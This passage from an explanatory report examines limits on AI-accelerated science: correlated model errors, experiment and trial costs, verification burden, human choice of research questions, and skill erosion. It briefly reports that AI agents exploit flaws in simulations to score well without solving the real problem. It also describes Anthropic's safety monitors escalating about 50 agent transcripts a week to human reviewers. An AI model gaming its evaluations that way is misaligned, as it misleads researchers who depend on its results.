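independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.8, a million models are worth only 1.25 independent judges, because they share most of their mistakes. Copies of a single model are probably even more alike. The formula does not apply when copies work on different tasks, so a million copies can still run a million analyses. But they cannot check one another in the way that a million scientists with different training could.

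### Experiments, checking and choosing questions

The number of human researchers and the hours they can work limit AI research much less than they used to. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent faster progress at Anthropic over the next year, which is the best evidence against the view that weak links will soon stop the acceleration. The finding may not apply to other sciences, because AI researchers test most of their ideas on their employers' computers and get many of their answers within hours or days. Both the experiments and the agents need computing power, but companies can buy more of it.

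In Wehr and colleagues' three psychology studies, computing cost about $114 per study, or $342 in total. Payments to volunteers came to about $4,500, which was 93% of the combined cost. The system had already removed most of the researchers' labour, which would normally be a large expense, so payments to volunteers were the main cost left.

Medicine has the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has doubled roughly every nine years. One estimate is $2.6 billion. After an AI system proposes a new molecule, testing it can still take ten years. Trials also need volunteers, who are already hard to recruit. More personalised treatments could make recruitment harder, because each one would suit fewer patients.

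Some of these limits depend on money. Governments and firms could build more laboratories and robots, and experiments can get cheaper, as human genome sequencing has by several orders of magnitude. Other limits are closer to fixed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic concedes that no intelligence could learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting.

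Existing data and simulations can replace some experiments, but someone still has to run the decisive ones. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect both methods to help AI scientists discard bad ideas without using many resources. But medical records mostly show past correlations, which may differ from what a new treatment would cause. Simulations simplify reality, and AI agents are good at finding flaws that let them score well without solving the real problem.

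Checking the results also takes human time. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one invented reference for every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one for every 277 in early 2026. They also describe a model of academic work in which AI speeds up some tasks but creates new ones, such as verifying its output, so researchers probably end up working more.

Better software could do some of this checking. A program can confirm that a reference exists more easily than a reviewer can, and journals could require authors to submit code that runs. Judging whether an argument is convincing is harder to automate, especially if the checking program misses the same kinds of errors as the program that wrote the paper. At Anthropic, people see very little of what agents do. The safety monitors refer about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, or roughly one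 in every one to two million transcripts. That may be enough to catch dangerous behaviour, but it can't replace scientific review.

People still choose most research questions. OpenAI says that its staff set its research priorities, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. In science more widely, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* that existing systems solve important problems within set limits but do not decide which question matters. Their own system starts from a question that a person supplies.

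It is hard to tell how much of this reflects the programs' lack of ability. Companies and funders may keep control of priorities even if a program chooses well, because they are paying for the work or worry about safety. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that ability is still part of the problem. A better test would give programs and scientists the same budget and let them choose their own questions. Several years later, judges would assess the results without knowing which came from programs.

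Automation could also weaken the human judgement it relies on. Doctoral students learn to judge research partly by writing, programming and analysing data themselves, and AI takes over these tasks first. Castellacci and colleagues cite two experiments in which people learned to program with or without a language model. On average, people learned as much with the model as without it. But those who had the model write solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. Universities can influence which habits students acquire, so a shortage of people who can check automated research is not inevitable.
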